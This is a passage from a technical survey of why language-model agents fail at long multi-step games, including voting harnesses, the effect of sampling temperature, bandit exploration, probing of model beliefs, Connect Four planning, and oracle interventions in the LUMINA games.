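3. The harness keeps asking until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other.
4. The winning answer supplies the position for the next call.

If there is only one competing wrong answer, which is the worst case, the vote chooses correctly with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

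With $p = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, the vote fails about once in a billion steps, giving a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle. Lowering $p$ to 0.99 cuts the chance to 34%, but increasing $k$ to 4 raises it to about 99%. The required lead $k$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so long tasks don't need many more votes per move.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without private reasoning, and set $k$ to 3. The first vote on each move used temperature zero and the others 0.1. The system made every move correctly.

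The formula assumes that errors are independent. In a preliminary test, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. Discarding long or badly formatted answers removed many of these cases, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

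A single step on which the model usually gives the same wrong answer can ruin the whole solution. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a step 40% of the time and one wrong answer the other 60%. Voting until one answer leads by $k = 3$ votes then picks the right answer only 23% of the time, and a larger $k$ lowers that further. The whole solution can't succeed more often than this, however reliable the model is on the other million steps. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that one bad phrasing doesn't affect them all.

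The Tower of Hanoi is also unusually well suited to voting. The position is fully visible, a known algorithm gives one correct move at each step, and the researchers put that algorithm in the prompt. In an unfamiliar game like those in ARC-AGI-3, nobody can supply the algorithm in advance. In Connect Four, a move may look good until the opponent wins ten moves later, and a model that overlooks this threat once may overlook it in every vote. In rock-paper-scissors, voting is harmful because it makes an agent more predictable. An agent that chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each will choose rock more and more often as the number of votes grows.

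In ordinary tic-tac-toe, voting alone has shown little benefit. In *LLMs for Game Theory*, Banfi and Gamage (2026) had LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, play against a deliberately imperfect opponent. They scored a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. Taking a majority vote over three lines of reasoning raised the average score from −0.082 to −0.075, while nearly doubling the number of calls to the model. When the prompt also contained similar positions with their best moves, voting raised the average from −0.001 to 0.048. Either change could be due to chance, since each setting had only 100 games.

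### How much of the gap comes from sampling

Agents still fall well short of oracle performance without random sampling. At temperature zero, the bomb-defusal agents had false beliefs and DeepSeek-R1 failed the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. Sinha and colleagues found that the trends in their running-sum task didn't depend on temperature.

Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Instrumenting Failure*. They had three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five small games with hidden information, including two simple forms of poker. At every decision, they asked the model how likely each possible hidden state was, such as each card the opponent might hold. They then compared its answer with the correct probabilities given an opponent playing a near-equilibrium strategy.

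At temperature zero, the models' error was 25% to 29%, meaning that this share of their probability would have to move between states to match the correct answer. Giving every state the same probability would have produced an error of about 34%. Never updating the starting probabilities would have produced an error of only about 20%, so the models' attempts to use the evidence made their beliefs worse on average. The errors were almost the same at temperature 0.2, at 25% to 30%, so random sampling can't be the main cause of these false beliefs, at least in small models.

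Temperature affected how the models acted, because greedy decoding (temperature zero) turned a tendency towards one move into a fixed response. Kingston and colleagues looked at 46 combinations of model, game and opponent in which the agent saw different situations with the same legal moves. The agent ignored those differences completely in 16 combinations at temperature zero, but in only 5 at temperature 0.2.

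An agent's score at temperature zero can therefore differ from its usual score for reasons other than luck. Bjarnason and colleagues tested another coding model, DeepSWE-preview, which solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero. They attribute the difference to exploration. Devstral-2 did about equally well at 0.2 and zero.

In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025), models had to work out how hidden systems behaved by interacting with them. Lowering the temperature to zero raised scores on some groups of tasks and lowered them on others, by up to 27 points. Averaged over the 12 groups, the change was less than half a point for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and about 1.5 points for Claude 4 Sonnet. If unlucky sampling caused most failures, removing the randomness should have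 consistently improved scores.

Random errors matter more when the model knows what to do and has to do it many times. GPT-4.1 mini made no repeated errors in the 10,000-step Tower of Hanoi test, so it would usually have avoided each mistake on another try. A single agent with an error rate of one in a thousand would still have had almost no chance of reaching the millionth move.

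## Bad choices from a correct picture of the game

On the first turn of the list game, the agent can see the whole list and knows that it must work from left to right. If it removes the 9 before the 7 on every replay of that turn, the mistake is a bad choice rather than the result of a false belief, a missing record or an unlucky token.

Bad choices of this kind take at least three forms:

- Too little exploration: the agent settles for the best option it has found, although it knows that it hasn't tried the others properly.
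- Failure to act on knowledge: the agent has the information that favors one move, and may even have written down the right answer, but makes another.
- Shallow look-ahead: the agent judges a move by its immediate result and misses what follows a few moves later.

Giving the agent different kinds of help shows why it chooses badly. An agent that explores too little should play well once someone shows it the results of the options it skipped. If the agent fails to act on its knowledge, a simple program that picks the move the agent estimates to be best should do better than the agent. If the agent looks too few moves ahead, its estimates are wrong, so that program would repeat its mistakes.

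### Bandits and the cost of settling too early

In a multi-armed bandit, a player chooses repeatedly among several options, called arms. Each arm gives a reward with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know, and the player sees only the result of the arm it chooses. The game has no changing position to track, so the player only has to decide at each step whether to choose the arm with the best record or learn more about another.

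The usual measure, which *DORA Explorer* also uses, is cumulative regret, the expected shortfall against a player who always pulls the best arm:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mathbb{E}[\mu_{a_t}]\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of pulls, $\mu^*$ is the average payout of the best arm, and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average payout of the arm pulled at step $t$.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) used a version with five buttons. One gave a point with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4, so pressing a wrong button earned 0.2 points less on average.

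| Strategy | Regret after 100 presses | Regret after 500 presses |
|---|---|---|
| Always press the same wrong button | 20 | 100 |
| Press at random | 16 | 80 |
| Press each button 20 times, then only the best | 16 | 16 |

The last row applies if the first 100 presses identify the right button. Regret grows as fast as in random play during those presses, then stops growing.

A greedy player presses each button once, then always picks the one with the best average. Suppose the best button pays nothing on its first press and at least one other button pays. The best button's average is 0, while the average of a button that has paid can fall but never reach 0, so the greedy player never presses the best button again. The probability of this happening is $0.4 \times (1 - 0.6^4)$, or about 35%.

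The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm avoids this trap by adding a bonus for uncertainty. One common version picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the arm's average payout so far, $n_a$ is how often the player has pulled it, and $t$ is the total number of pulls. The bonus shrinks as the player learns about an arm and slowly grows while the player ignores it, so every arm eventually gets another chance.

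Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now very old. GPT-4 played 20 games of 500 rounds with the most basic prompt and a temperature of zero. In more than 60% of the games, it pressed the best button only a few times and then never again. Only one of the configurations the researchers tried produced good exploration. It combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning, and a summary of the number of presses and average payout for each button.

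The same prompt failed when it contained the raw list of results instead of the summary. Some of GPT-4's trouble therefore came from tallying the results, and would belong with the false beliefs discussed earlier. A harness can easily calculate five averages, but in a larger game it may be hard to know what to summarize.

### Greedy models that had done the calculation

To study why models do badly at bandits, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested three sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, on 64 bandits with 50 steps each. With ten arms and written step-by-step reasoning, the smallest model (2 billion parameters) tried four arms on average, and the two larger ones (9 and 27 billion) tried six or seven. The models tried few new arms after the tenth step. Without written reasoning, all three models tried only two or three arms.

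The smallest model also tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its history, even when that action earned low rewards. This resembles self-conditioning, in which a model repeats its earlier errors. When one action appeared many times, the smallest model chose it 96% of the time and the largest model 14%. The largest model's weakness was that it kept choosing the action with the best record so far.

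Greedy play can be a reasonable choice in a short game. With 20 arms and 50 steps, the two larger models had lower regret than UCB, which must spend its first 20 steps trying each arm once. Schmied and colleagues attribute this result to the game's short length. A fair test of exploration needs enough steps for the player to benefit from what it learns.

The evidence that a lack of exploration held the models back was clearer with ten arms. When the harness tried every arm once at the start, the 27-billion-parameter model nearly matched UCB, so it could choose well once it had results for all of them.

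The researchers then asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the value of each arm, and act on the result. It identified the right arm in 87% of its calculations. Even when it did, it chose that arm only 21% of the time and the best of the arms it had already tried 58% of the time. The paper's introduction gives the 58% figure as 64%. In Foster's tests of matching pennies, described earlier, newer models similarly calculated the right probabilities and then argued for a single move.

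Smaller models may not understand the game well enough to have this problem. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three arms and found that Qwen2.5-7B identified the right arm in only 13.7% of steps. When it did, it chose that arm 41.6% of the time. Improving its choices would help little while it identifies the right arm so rarely.

### Search tasks with traps

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three games that, unlike bandits, have far too many options to try them all. The agent gets a fixed number of queries, and its score is the best result it finds as a share of the maximum. Each game contains traps that look promising early but lead nowhere.

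In HillSearch, the agent picks a point on a line from 0 to 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve there. The curve has one narrow peak of height 20 and seven decoys no higher than 5. In TreeSearch, the agent moves along branches and collects rewards. Rewards on trap branches start high and then stall, while rewards on good branches start low and keep rising.

MaxSatSearch has 15 true-or-false variables and 120 hidden conditions, and after each guess the agent learns how many conditions it met. Eighty of the conditions are copies of one condition, which requires four particular variables to have the right values. The other 40 don't involve those four variables, so meeting more of them gives no clue about the four. A random guess meets the repeated condition one time in 16, so 48 random guesses would meet it at least once about 95% of the time.

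JafariRaviz and colleagues compared the models with programs a few lines long. For HillSearch, the program spends 80% of its queries on points spread across the line and the rest near the best point it has found. The table gives average scores with 48 queries. The second number in each cell comes from splitting the queries among four independent runs of 12 and keeping the best result.

| Player | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
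|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.94 | 0.78 / 0.76 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 / 0.79 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.66 / 0.71 |
| GPT-5 nano, medium reasoning | 0.48 / 0.96 | 0.68 / 0.95 | 0.54 / 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no reasoning | 0.33 / 0.66 | 0.71 / 0.96 | 0.45 / 0.63 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

In failed games, Qwen2.5-7B explored the line for about six queries and then stayed near a decoy. In the tree, it followed whichever branch it entered to the end. GPT-5 mini scored lower with medium reasoning than with minimal reasoning on all three games.

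The most informative result is that the models do better when their 48 queries are split across four separate runs. A player could ask the same 48 questions in a single run, so splitting can't help one who searches well. It helps the models because they get stuck, and a new run lets them start the search over.

Let $q(x)$ be the probability of success with a share $x$ of the queries. Splitting them among $p$ runs helps when

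$$1 - \left(1 - q(x/p)\right)^p > q(x)$$

Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with all the queries and 14% of the time with half. If it splits the queries between two runs, at least one succeeds about 26% of the time. If the agent had instead succeeded 90% of the time with all the queries and 64% with half, splitting them would lower its chance of success from 90% to 87%.

Six periodic summaries over a game of HillSearch also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.33 to 0.62. Besides shortening the history, these summaries listed the stretches of the line that the model hadn't explored and prompted it to consider whether it was stuck near a local peak, which comes close to giving it instructions.

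The simple programs have an advantage because the people who wrote them also designed the traps. The full-size GPT-5 ran only with minimal reasoning, so the study doesn't measure how well a frontier model explores when it can think for longer.

More recent tests suggest that the weakness persists in some settings. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), models took noisy measurements of options on a grid and then picked one. A model could fall short by never measuring the best option or by failing to pick the best one it had measured. GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, lost 0.93 points in the first way and 0.16 in the second, so about 85% of its shortfall came from exploration. The older Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.70 and 0.38 points, respectively. Both models ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

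*RoboQuest* (2026), which tests agents on physical tasks, reports that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol failed mostly because they explored poorly and made bad decisions. When the researchers gave them the hidden information, they carried out the physical skills reliably. Some of the evidence they lacked was in hiding places they never opened.

Yet GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning retained, explored efficiently enough to beat the human baseline on most ARC-AGI-3 levels. It isn't known how much of the newest models' remaining trouble in other games comes from the task, the reasoning setting or the harness.

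### From what the model represents to what it does

In the UCB experiment, the researchers could read the model's calculation in its output. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for knowledge that a model might not write down. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, which are open models whose internal numbers researchers can inspect.

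The models played three kinds of game with hidden information:

- In repeated two-action games, both players choose A or B at the same time. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from past rounds.
- In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
- In The Chameleon, all but one of four players know a secret word. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who doesn't know it.

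As a model reads a prompt, each layer turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe tries to extract a fact from that list with weighted sums:

$$f(h) = Wh + b$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and $W$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to the data. The researchers fitted the probes on games where they knew the hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, and tested them on other games. They used the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move. They also asked the model directly for the same facts.

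The probes were more accurate than the model's own answers for four of the five facts tested. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method than a fitted probe. In their earlier poker experiments, Kingston and colleagues relied on small models' answers about hidden cards. Sobotka and colleagues' results suggest that such answers can understate the information available to a model.

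That information was still far from perfect. Sobotka and colleagues call the difference between the facts and what the probes can recover the observation-belief gap. When the prompt described two possible types of opponent with different habits, the probes for the larger models identified the right one more than 75% of the time. When each type also behaved differently in red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. Information about the first and last rounds was also easier to recover from Llama's activations than information about the middle rounds.

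The models became worse at using new evidence as a game went on. In the early rounds, Llama's internal estimates changed by about as much as the belief update described earlier requires, but later they changed too little. By round 10 of the two-action games, the correlation between the models' updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its starting value.

### How much better the models could have played

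Sobotka and colleagues then took the probe's estimate of the opponent's habits and calculated the best move against it. A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose action A earns the model 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while action B earns 3 and 5. If the probe indicates that the opponent plays A 30% of the time, the expected payoffs are

$$A:\ 0.3 \times 6 + 0.7 \times 2 = 3.2 \qquad\qquad B:\ 0.3 \times 3 + 0.7 \times 5 = 4.4$$

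Always playing B earns 4.4. A model that plays A with probability 0.6 earns 3.68, which is less than it would earn by tossing a coin to choose between A and B.

Playing the best move against the decoded estimate would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of the two-action games. This figure can overstate the problem because it counts any gain, however small. In the example, a model that played B with probability 0.99 would still count as improvable, by about a hundredth of a point. The size of the missed gain is a better measure. Llama achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, and playing the best move against its decoded estimates would have achieved 96.2% of the rest. The gap persisted when the researchers considered only each model's most likely move.

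Some of the loss came from Llama's preference for the label A rather than from its strategy. Llama often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, but a much lower probability when it was labeled B. Reversing the order of the two options didn't remove this preference. Writing the decoded estimate into the prompt made the choices more balanced but didn't consistently raise payoffs across the games.

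The models also had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, which makes the test much harder than ordinary play. The 95% figure applies only to these three models under these conditions and doesn't cover the poker game or The Chameleon.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover certain information. It doesn't show that the model uses that information, or that it believes anything in the everyday sense. Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the estimate that the probe recovers, and they state that this definition doesn't assume the model uses the estimate.

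A probe can also do part of the calculation itself. To check for this, the researchers fitted the same kind of linear formula to the raw record of the game instead of the activations. It did no better than chance at identifying the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium, so the model must have done the difficult part of those calculations. But it came close to the probe in estimating how often the opponent plays A. The 95% result depends on this estimate, which takes little more than counting past moves.

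The payoff result doesn't depend on the probe, though. The models also played worse than their own stated estimates of the opponent's habits would have allowed.

To test whether the probed information affects moves, the researchers added the probe's weights to the activations to push the model towards a chosen belief. They then compared its moves with those it made when that belief was true. In the two-action games, the moves shifted towards those comparison moves in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was about 50%. The information has some influence on the model's choices, but either the influence is weak or the probe captures only part of what determines the move.

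Good play doesn't always require information that a probe can find. In one version of the two-action games, the model had to infer the opponent's type from its payoffs. Probes performed worst in this version, yet Llama chose the best reply to the opponent's true type 94% of the time. It may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without inferring the type.

Researchers can't inspect the activations of closed models such as GPT-5, so Sobotka and colleagues could only compare these models' stated beliefs with their moves. For GPT-5.4 mini, acting on its stated beliefs would have raised the payoff in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, mostly lost the bias towards particular letters.

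*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in grid worlds. The models often represented the state and the value of possible actions more reliably than their behavior suggested. Changes in a model's beliefs during its reasoning also did not consistently explain changes in its preferred action.

### Looking ahead in Connect Four

In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Each disc lands on top of those below it. Players know the rules and can see the whole board, so they have nothing to explore. The difficulty is in working out what will happen next.

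Suppose the opponent has discs in columns 3 and 4 of the bottom row, and the rest of that row is empty. The opponent can't win on its next move, so an agent that checks only one move ahead finds no threat and plays somewhere else. The opponent then takes column 5. It now has three in a row and can complete the line in column 2 or column 6, and the agent can block only one.

To survive, the agent had to take column 2 or column 5 a turn earlier. It could have seen this by looking four moves ahead: its own move, the opponent's third disc, its block and the winning disc. Threats become harder to see later in the game because every disc creates a landing place above it. A player who blocks one line may give the opponent the square that completes another.

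With seven legal moves at each turn, there are at most $7^4 = 2{,}401$ sequences of four moves. A program can check them almost instantly, but a language model would need a great deal of text to write them all out. The model has to choose which sequences to consider, and it may leave out the one that loses.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, divides this kind of planning into searching through possible moves and evaluating the positions where the search ends. When there isn't time to search to the end of the game, minimax likewise stops at a chosen depth and uses estimated values for the positions there in place of wins and losses.

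Beating a random opponent is weak evidence of this skill. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a Connect Four network, not a language model, that beat a random player in more than 99% of games but lost all 800 games to a program that searched four moves ahead. The language models in PlyBench showed the same contrast in ten-game matches.

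Rada and Lisý chose Connect Four partly because players must anticipate several threats at once. Missed double threats could plausibly explain the losses, but confirming this would require grades for individual moves. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) examined planning more directly in a related game where pieces stay where they are placed instead of falling. It reconstructed the lines of play that 14 models considered in their written reasoning and characterized their planning as short-sighted.

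A separate search program can look ahead for the model. Rada and Lisý describe two ways to divide the work. In RAP, the language model predicts the result of each move and evaluates the resulting positions, while tree search selects which lines to follow. In Code World Models, mentioned earlier, an ordinary planning algorithm chooses moves using code the language model wrote.

In Connect Four, the MCTS program already beats the models, so a model that passed every decision to it would play as well as the program does. Its score would then measure the search, not the model's ability to plan. The model matters more in an unfamiliar game, where it has to work out the rules, because a search based on wrong rules will find the wrong move. Schema, which planned using rules the model had written, showed how useful this combination can be in ARC-AGI-3.

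Rada and Lisý didn't test the newest frontier models, so their results leave open whether those models look ahead any better.

### Training on whole games

Reinforcement learning can change the model itself by having it play many games and making the reasoning and moves that led to higher rewards more likely. In a game of several turns, the training method also has to assign credit to individual moves for a result that comes only at the end.

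Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma 2 model in this way on tic-tac-toe, scoring a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. They added a component that estimates how good each position is, so that training could credit a move for improving the position. The model's average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against a random player and from −0.95 to 0 against MCTS.

For comparison, GPT-5 nano, without special training, averaged −0.25 against the MCTS program in PlyBench, though the two programs may differ in strength. The trained model had practiced against the same types of opponent it faced in the test, and it needed a list of the legal moves in its prompt to do well.

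On bandits with ten arms, training raised the share of arms that the small model tried by 12 percentage points. An extra reward for trying a new arm raised the share more, from about 50% to 70%. The model still explored less than it should have. When Schmied and colleagues instead trained it to imitate 32,000 games played by UCB, its regret came close to UCB's. But this method requires an expert to imitate, which an agent in an unfamiliar game won't have.

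### REAPER: learning from finished games without retraining

Rada and Lisý tried to improve play without changing the model. Their system, REAPER, keeps a memory of past games and puts useful parts of it in the prompt:

1. Before each move, the system retrieves similar positions from earlier games, along with a short list of general rules.
2. The model uses them to choose a move, and the system stores the move until the game ends.
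3. After the game, the model reviews every move. It judges whether the move was sound when played, and separately whether it helped or hurt the final result.
4. After a set number of games, the model turns these reviews into a new list of rules, merging rules that overlap and dropping those that new evidence contradicts.

The two judgements in step 3 address the problem of assigning credit to individual moves. If a player makes three good moves and then a blunder, a memory that records only the result will label all four as bad. A review can keep the first three as examples to follow. It also benefits from hindsight, because the record now includes the winning reply that the agent overlooked.

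Rada and Lisý tested GPT-5 nano with medium reasoning against a perfect tic-tac-toe player, so the best possible result was a draw. The system learned from 100 games in five batches, and they repeated the whole process ten times.

| System | Final draw rate |
|---|---|
| Direct adaptation of an earlier memory system | 0% |
| Improved memory, labeled only with game results | 81.8% |
| Memory with a review of each move | 82.6% |
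| REAPER, with reviews and rules | 86.8% |

The first system failed mostly because it produced invalid moves or output the program couldn't read, which better engineering fixed. The reviews alone then added less than a point, while the general rules added about four. The rules also cover positions the agent has never seen, which the stored examples can't do directly. REAPER used fewer tokens per move than the system with the simpler memory, so longer reasoning doesn't explain its advantage.

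After 100 practice games, the agent still failed to draw about 13% of the time in tic-tac-toe, a game that a program can solve completely. Rada and Lisý tested REAPER only on tic-tac-toe and leave open whether it would help in larger games, where the agent will rarely see the same position twice.

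## Experiments that tell the causes apart

REAPER relies on a model's own review of a finished game to find the move that lost it. Even if the review picks the right move, it may not show why the agent made it. Truncation can remove a fact and leave the agent with a false belief. A random slip can enter the history, where self-conditioning makes further errors more likely. An agent that acts sensibly on a false belief can make the same moves as one with a bad plan.

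### One failure with two defensible labels

Besides the list game, Rakhsha and colleagues used a tree game, in which the agent searches a tree of nodes for one that holds a particular value. Calling get_children on a node returns the names and values of the nodes directly below it.

Suppose the tree has three branches, A, B and C, with two nodes below each. The target is below C, and the agent has nine turns. Here is a made-up run:

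1. On turns 1 to 3, the agent opens A and the two nodes below it, and finds nothing.
2. On turns 4 to 6, it does the same with B.
3. The harness shows only the last three turns, so on turn 7 the search of A is gone. The original task text is still in the prompt, and it lists what lies below A, B and C as unknown.
4. The agent writes "A and C are still unexplored", opens A again and spends its last turns there.

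One reader could call this a memory failure, because the harness removed the record and the agent's belief fits the text that remained. Another could call it a false assumption, because the oldest visible turn is turn 4 and the agent could have inferred that it had already spent three turns somewhere, most obviously at A. Someone who saw only the moves would probably call it bad planning.

Rerunning turn 7 with something changed might help settle the argument about the cause, but reading the run more closely won't. The agent will probably open C if the harness restores the first three turns, but it will probably also open C if someone tells it that A and B are finished, or just tells it to open C. Each change breaks the same chain of events, so one successful rerun shows only that a certain kind of help was enough. To find out which kind matters most, an experimenter has to compare several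 of them over many games.

### Oracle interventions in LUMINA

Rakhsha and colleagues made this comparison with oracle interventions, which supply one skill perfectly. The rise in the agent's success rate measures how much its weakness in that skill was lowering the rate. The method needs a program that knows the true state and the best moves at every turn, so the researchers built their own games. The third game, after the list and the tree, is a square grid with holes. The agent knows its starting point and the goal, moves one square at a time, and has to reach the goal within a budget. Stepping into a hole uses up extra budget.

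They tested three interventions:

- Planning: the agent receives a description of a subtask that takes one turn and needs no thought about later turns. Completing it is always an optimal move.
- State tracking: the agent receives a short, correct description of the current state, such as its position in the grid.
- History pruning: the harness removes all the earlier turns from the prompt.

Pruning makes sense only together with state tracking, because an agent that could see neither its past moves nor the current state would have no way of knowing where it was. That leaves six combinations instead of eight:

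| Help | What the agent sees besides the task |
|---|---|
| None | Full history |
| Planning | Full history, next subtask |
| State | Full history, current state |
| State and planning | Full history, current state, next subtask |
| State and pruning | Current state |
| State, planning and pruning | Current state, next subtask |

The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move but didn't use their extended thinking mode. The prompts included example games with the same kinds of hints the models would receive, because the models did worse when the examples and the real game had different formats.

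Success fell steeply as the games got longer. In some conditions it was almost zero while step accuracy was still above 60%, which is the compounding pattern described earlier. The gap between the two measures was particularly large in the list game, probably because a wrong removal there cannot be undone.

Most of the interventions raised the success rate, but the best one depended on the game. In the list game, pruning the history worked best. An agent that sees only the current list can treat each turn as a new puzzle with one removal, much as MAKER did with the Tower of Hanoi. Without pruning, the prompt also contains the original list and the agent's reasoning about earlier versions of it.

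State tracking helped most in the tree game, where the agent often has to return to an earlier branch. In the grid game, state tracking made little difference, planning hints helped, and pruning hurt performance.

A perfect player who knows the current state doesn't need the history, but losing it may harm an LLM agent because the game state doesn't include the agent's plan. An agent that has decided to go around a hole on the left might, without its history, decide on the next turn to go around it on the right, and then switch again. Rakhsha and colleagues similarly suggest that it helps an agent in the grid to know where it has come from.

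### Small models, large models and pruning

To compare models of different sizes, the researchers gave the larger models longer games, because a model that already wins 90% of its games can gain at most 10 percentage points from help. In the list and tree games, they chose lengths at which each model won about 30% of the time. In the grid game, the larger models' win rates never fell that low, so the researchers settled for a win rate of about 75%.

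Pruning helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and hurt those with 14 and 32 billion. The larger models gained more from state tracking, and planning hints helped about equally at every size.

These averages cover all three games. In the list game alone, pruning helped Qwen3 models of every size, so the harm to the larger ones must come mainly from the other two games. Also in the list game, Gemma 3 models gained from state tracking and pruning but hardly at all from planning hints, while the much larger GPT-4o did slightly worse with pruning. A larger model may be better at ignoring stale text and at reusing what is still valuable in its earlier reasoning, so pruning would help it less and hurt it more.

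Matching the success rates meant that the larger models played longer games, so their greater benefit from state tracking may come from game length rather than model size. The grid game is also hard to compare with the others because the agent starts at 75% success. It can gain at most 25 points, so a useful intervention will look weaker there than in a game that starts at 30%.

The interventions are also imperfect. A hint is just more text in the prompt, and if the model ignores or misreads it, the skill being tested will look less important than it is. Rakhsha and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that adding an oracle for following instructions would strengthen the analysis. Planning hints can also make planning look more important than it is, because the program works out each hint from the true state, so a good hint also carries information about the state. In the tree example,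 "open C next" helps even an agent whose failure had nothing to do with planning.

Pruning shortens the prompt, removes stale facts and removes the agent's own past mistakes, which could otherwise cause self-conditioning. LUMINA shows the combined effect of these three changes but not how much each contributes.

All the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Preliminary runs with extended thinking did worse because they hit token limits, so the main results come from models run without it. Since thinking greatly reduced self-conditioning in the running-sum experiments, a current reasoning model might well have a different weak point in the same games.

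### Dividing the credit between two causes

Interventions can also interact. Take a made-up game in which the agent has to track its position and also remember rules that it discovered early on. The experimenter can supply the position, restore the early turns that the harness dropped, or do both:

| Help | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| State supplied | 45% |
| Memory restored | 50% |
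| Both | 85% |

Supplying the state adds 15 points, restoring the memory adds 20, and doing both adds 55. That is 20 points more than the two separate gains combined, because an agent that has forgotten the rules or is wrong about its position still loses.

The credit for each kind of help therefore depends on which one the experimenter adds first. One fair way to handle this is to average over both orders:

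| Order | Credit to state | Credit to memory |
|---|---|---|
| State first | 45 − 30 = 15 | 85 − 45 = 40 |
| Memory first | 85 − 50 = 35 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| Average | 25 | 30 |

The averages add up to the full 55 points. Game theorists call this the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. If $v$ is the success rate with a given set of help, the credit to state is

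$$\phi_{\text{state}} = \tfrac12\Big[\big(v(\text{state}) - v(\text{none})\big) + \big(v(\text{both}) - v(\text{memory})\big)\Big]$$

With three kinds of help there are six orders to average over.

The result is a convention for sharing credit, not a count of games lost to each cause. If help never turns a win into a loss, the two kinds of help, each given alone, rescue at most 35 different games in every 100 between them. Both together rescue 55, so the agent wins at least 20 of those games only when it has both. It makes little sense to attribute these 20 losses to one problem or the other, and the formula splits them equally.

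The interaction can also go the other way. Suppose either kind of help alone raises success from 30% to 60%, and both together raise it to 65%. The separate gains add up to 60 points but the joint gain is only 35, because either kind of help would have rescued many of the same games. An experimenter who tried only one kind of help would greatly overestimate its importance. The tree search showed the same overlap.

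Measuring an interaction takes many games because it combines four success rates, each with its own sampling error. With 100 separate games per condition, the 20-point interaction has a 95% confidence interval of about ±18 points. With 1,000 games per condition, the interval narrows to about ±6 points.

The method also needs a result for every combination. LUMINA can supply all four results for planning and state tracking, but only three for state tracking and pruning, because pruning can't be used without state tracking. State tracking therefore always has to come first, so there is no second order to include in the average.

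### Labelling recorded failures

Most tasks outside small games have no program that can supply the true state or the best move, so researchers usually read the records of failed runs and label each with a cause. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5 mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*. They collected 3,132 runs, of which 1,995 failed, in four domains: websites, operating-system commands, database queries and a simulated pair of robot arms that move colored cubes.

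They measured a task's length by the fewest actions an optimal agent would need, so an agent's own inefficiency, such as repeating a failed click, doesn't count toward the length. They then made tasks longer in two ways. For operating systems and databases, they added steps that the agent couldn't skip, such as a permission check. For websites and robot arms, they joined several independent tasks into one.

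Success fell in every domain as the tasks got longer. With the robot arms, GPT-5 mini went from 92.6% on the shortest tasks to 40.7%, 25.9% and then 7.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet went from 96.3% to 3.7%. The drop on websites and operating systems is harder to interpret because those tasks were built from ones that GPT-5 mini had solved in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so a second run would have scored somewhat lower even without added steps.

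Their seven labels were:

| Label | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Environment | The agent missed a change or an error, such as a refused command |
| Instruction | The task was unclear, or the agent followed only part of it |
| False assumption | The agent treated something it hadn't checked as a fact |
| Planning error | The agent chose the wrong steps, order or action |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent ignored something that was still in its context |
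| Memory limitation | The agent lost something that no longer fit in its context |
| History error accumulation | The agent built later steps on an early mistake |

Wang and colleagues state that several labels can apply to one run. Distinguishing forgetting from memory limitation is useful because a larger context window could help only with memory limitation. But their longer definition of forgetting also mentions limited context windows, so the two labels aren't clearly separate.

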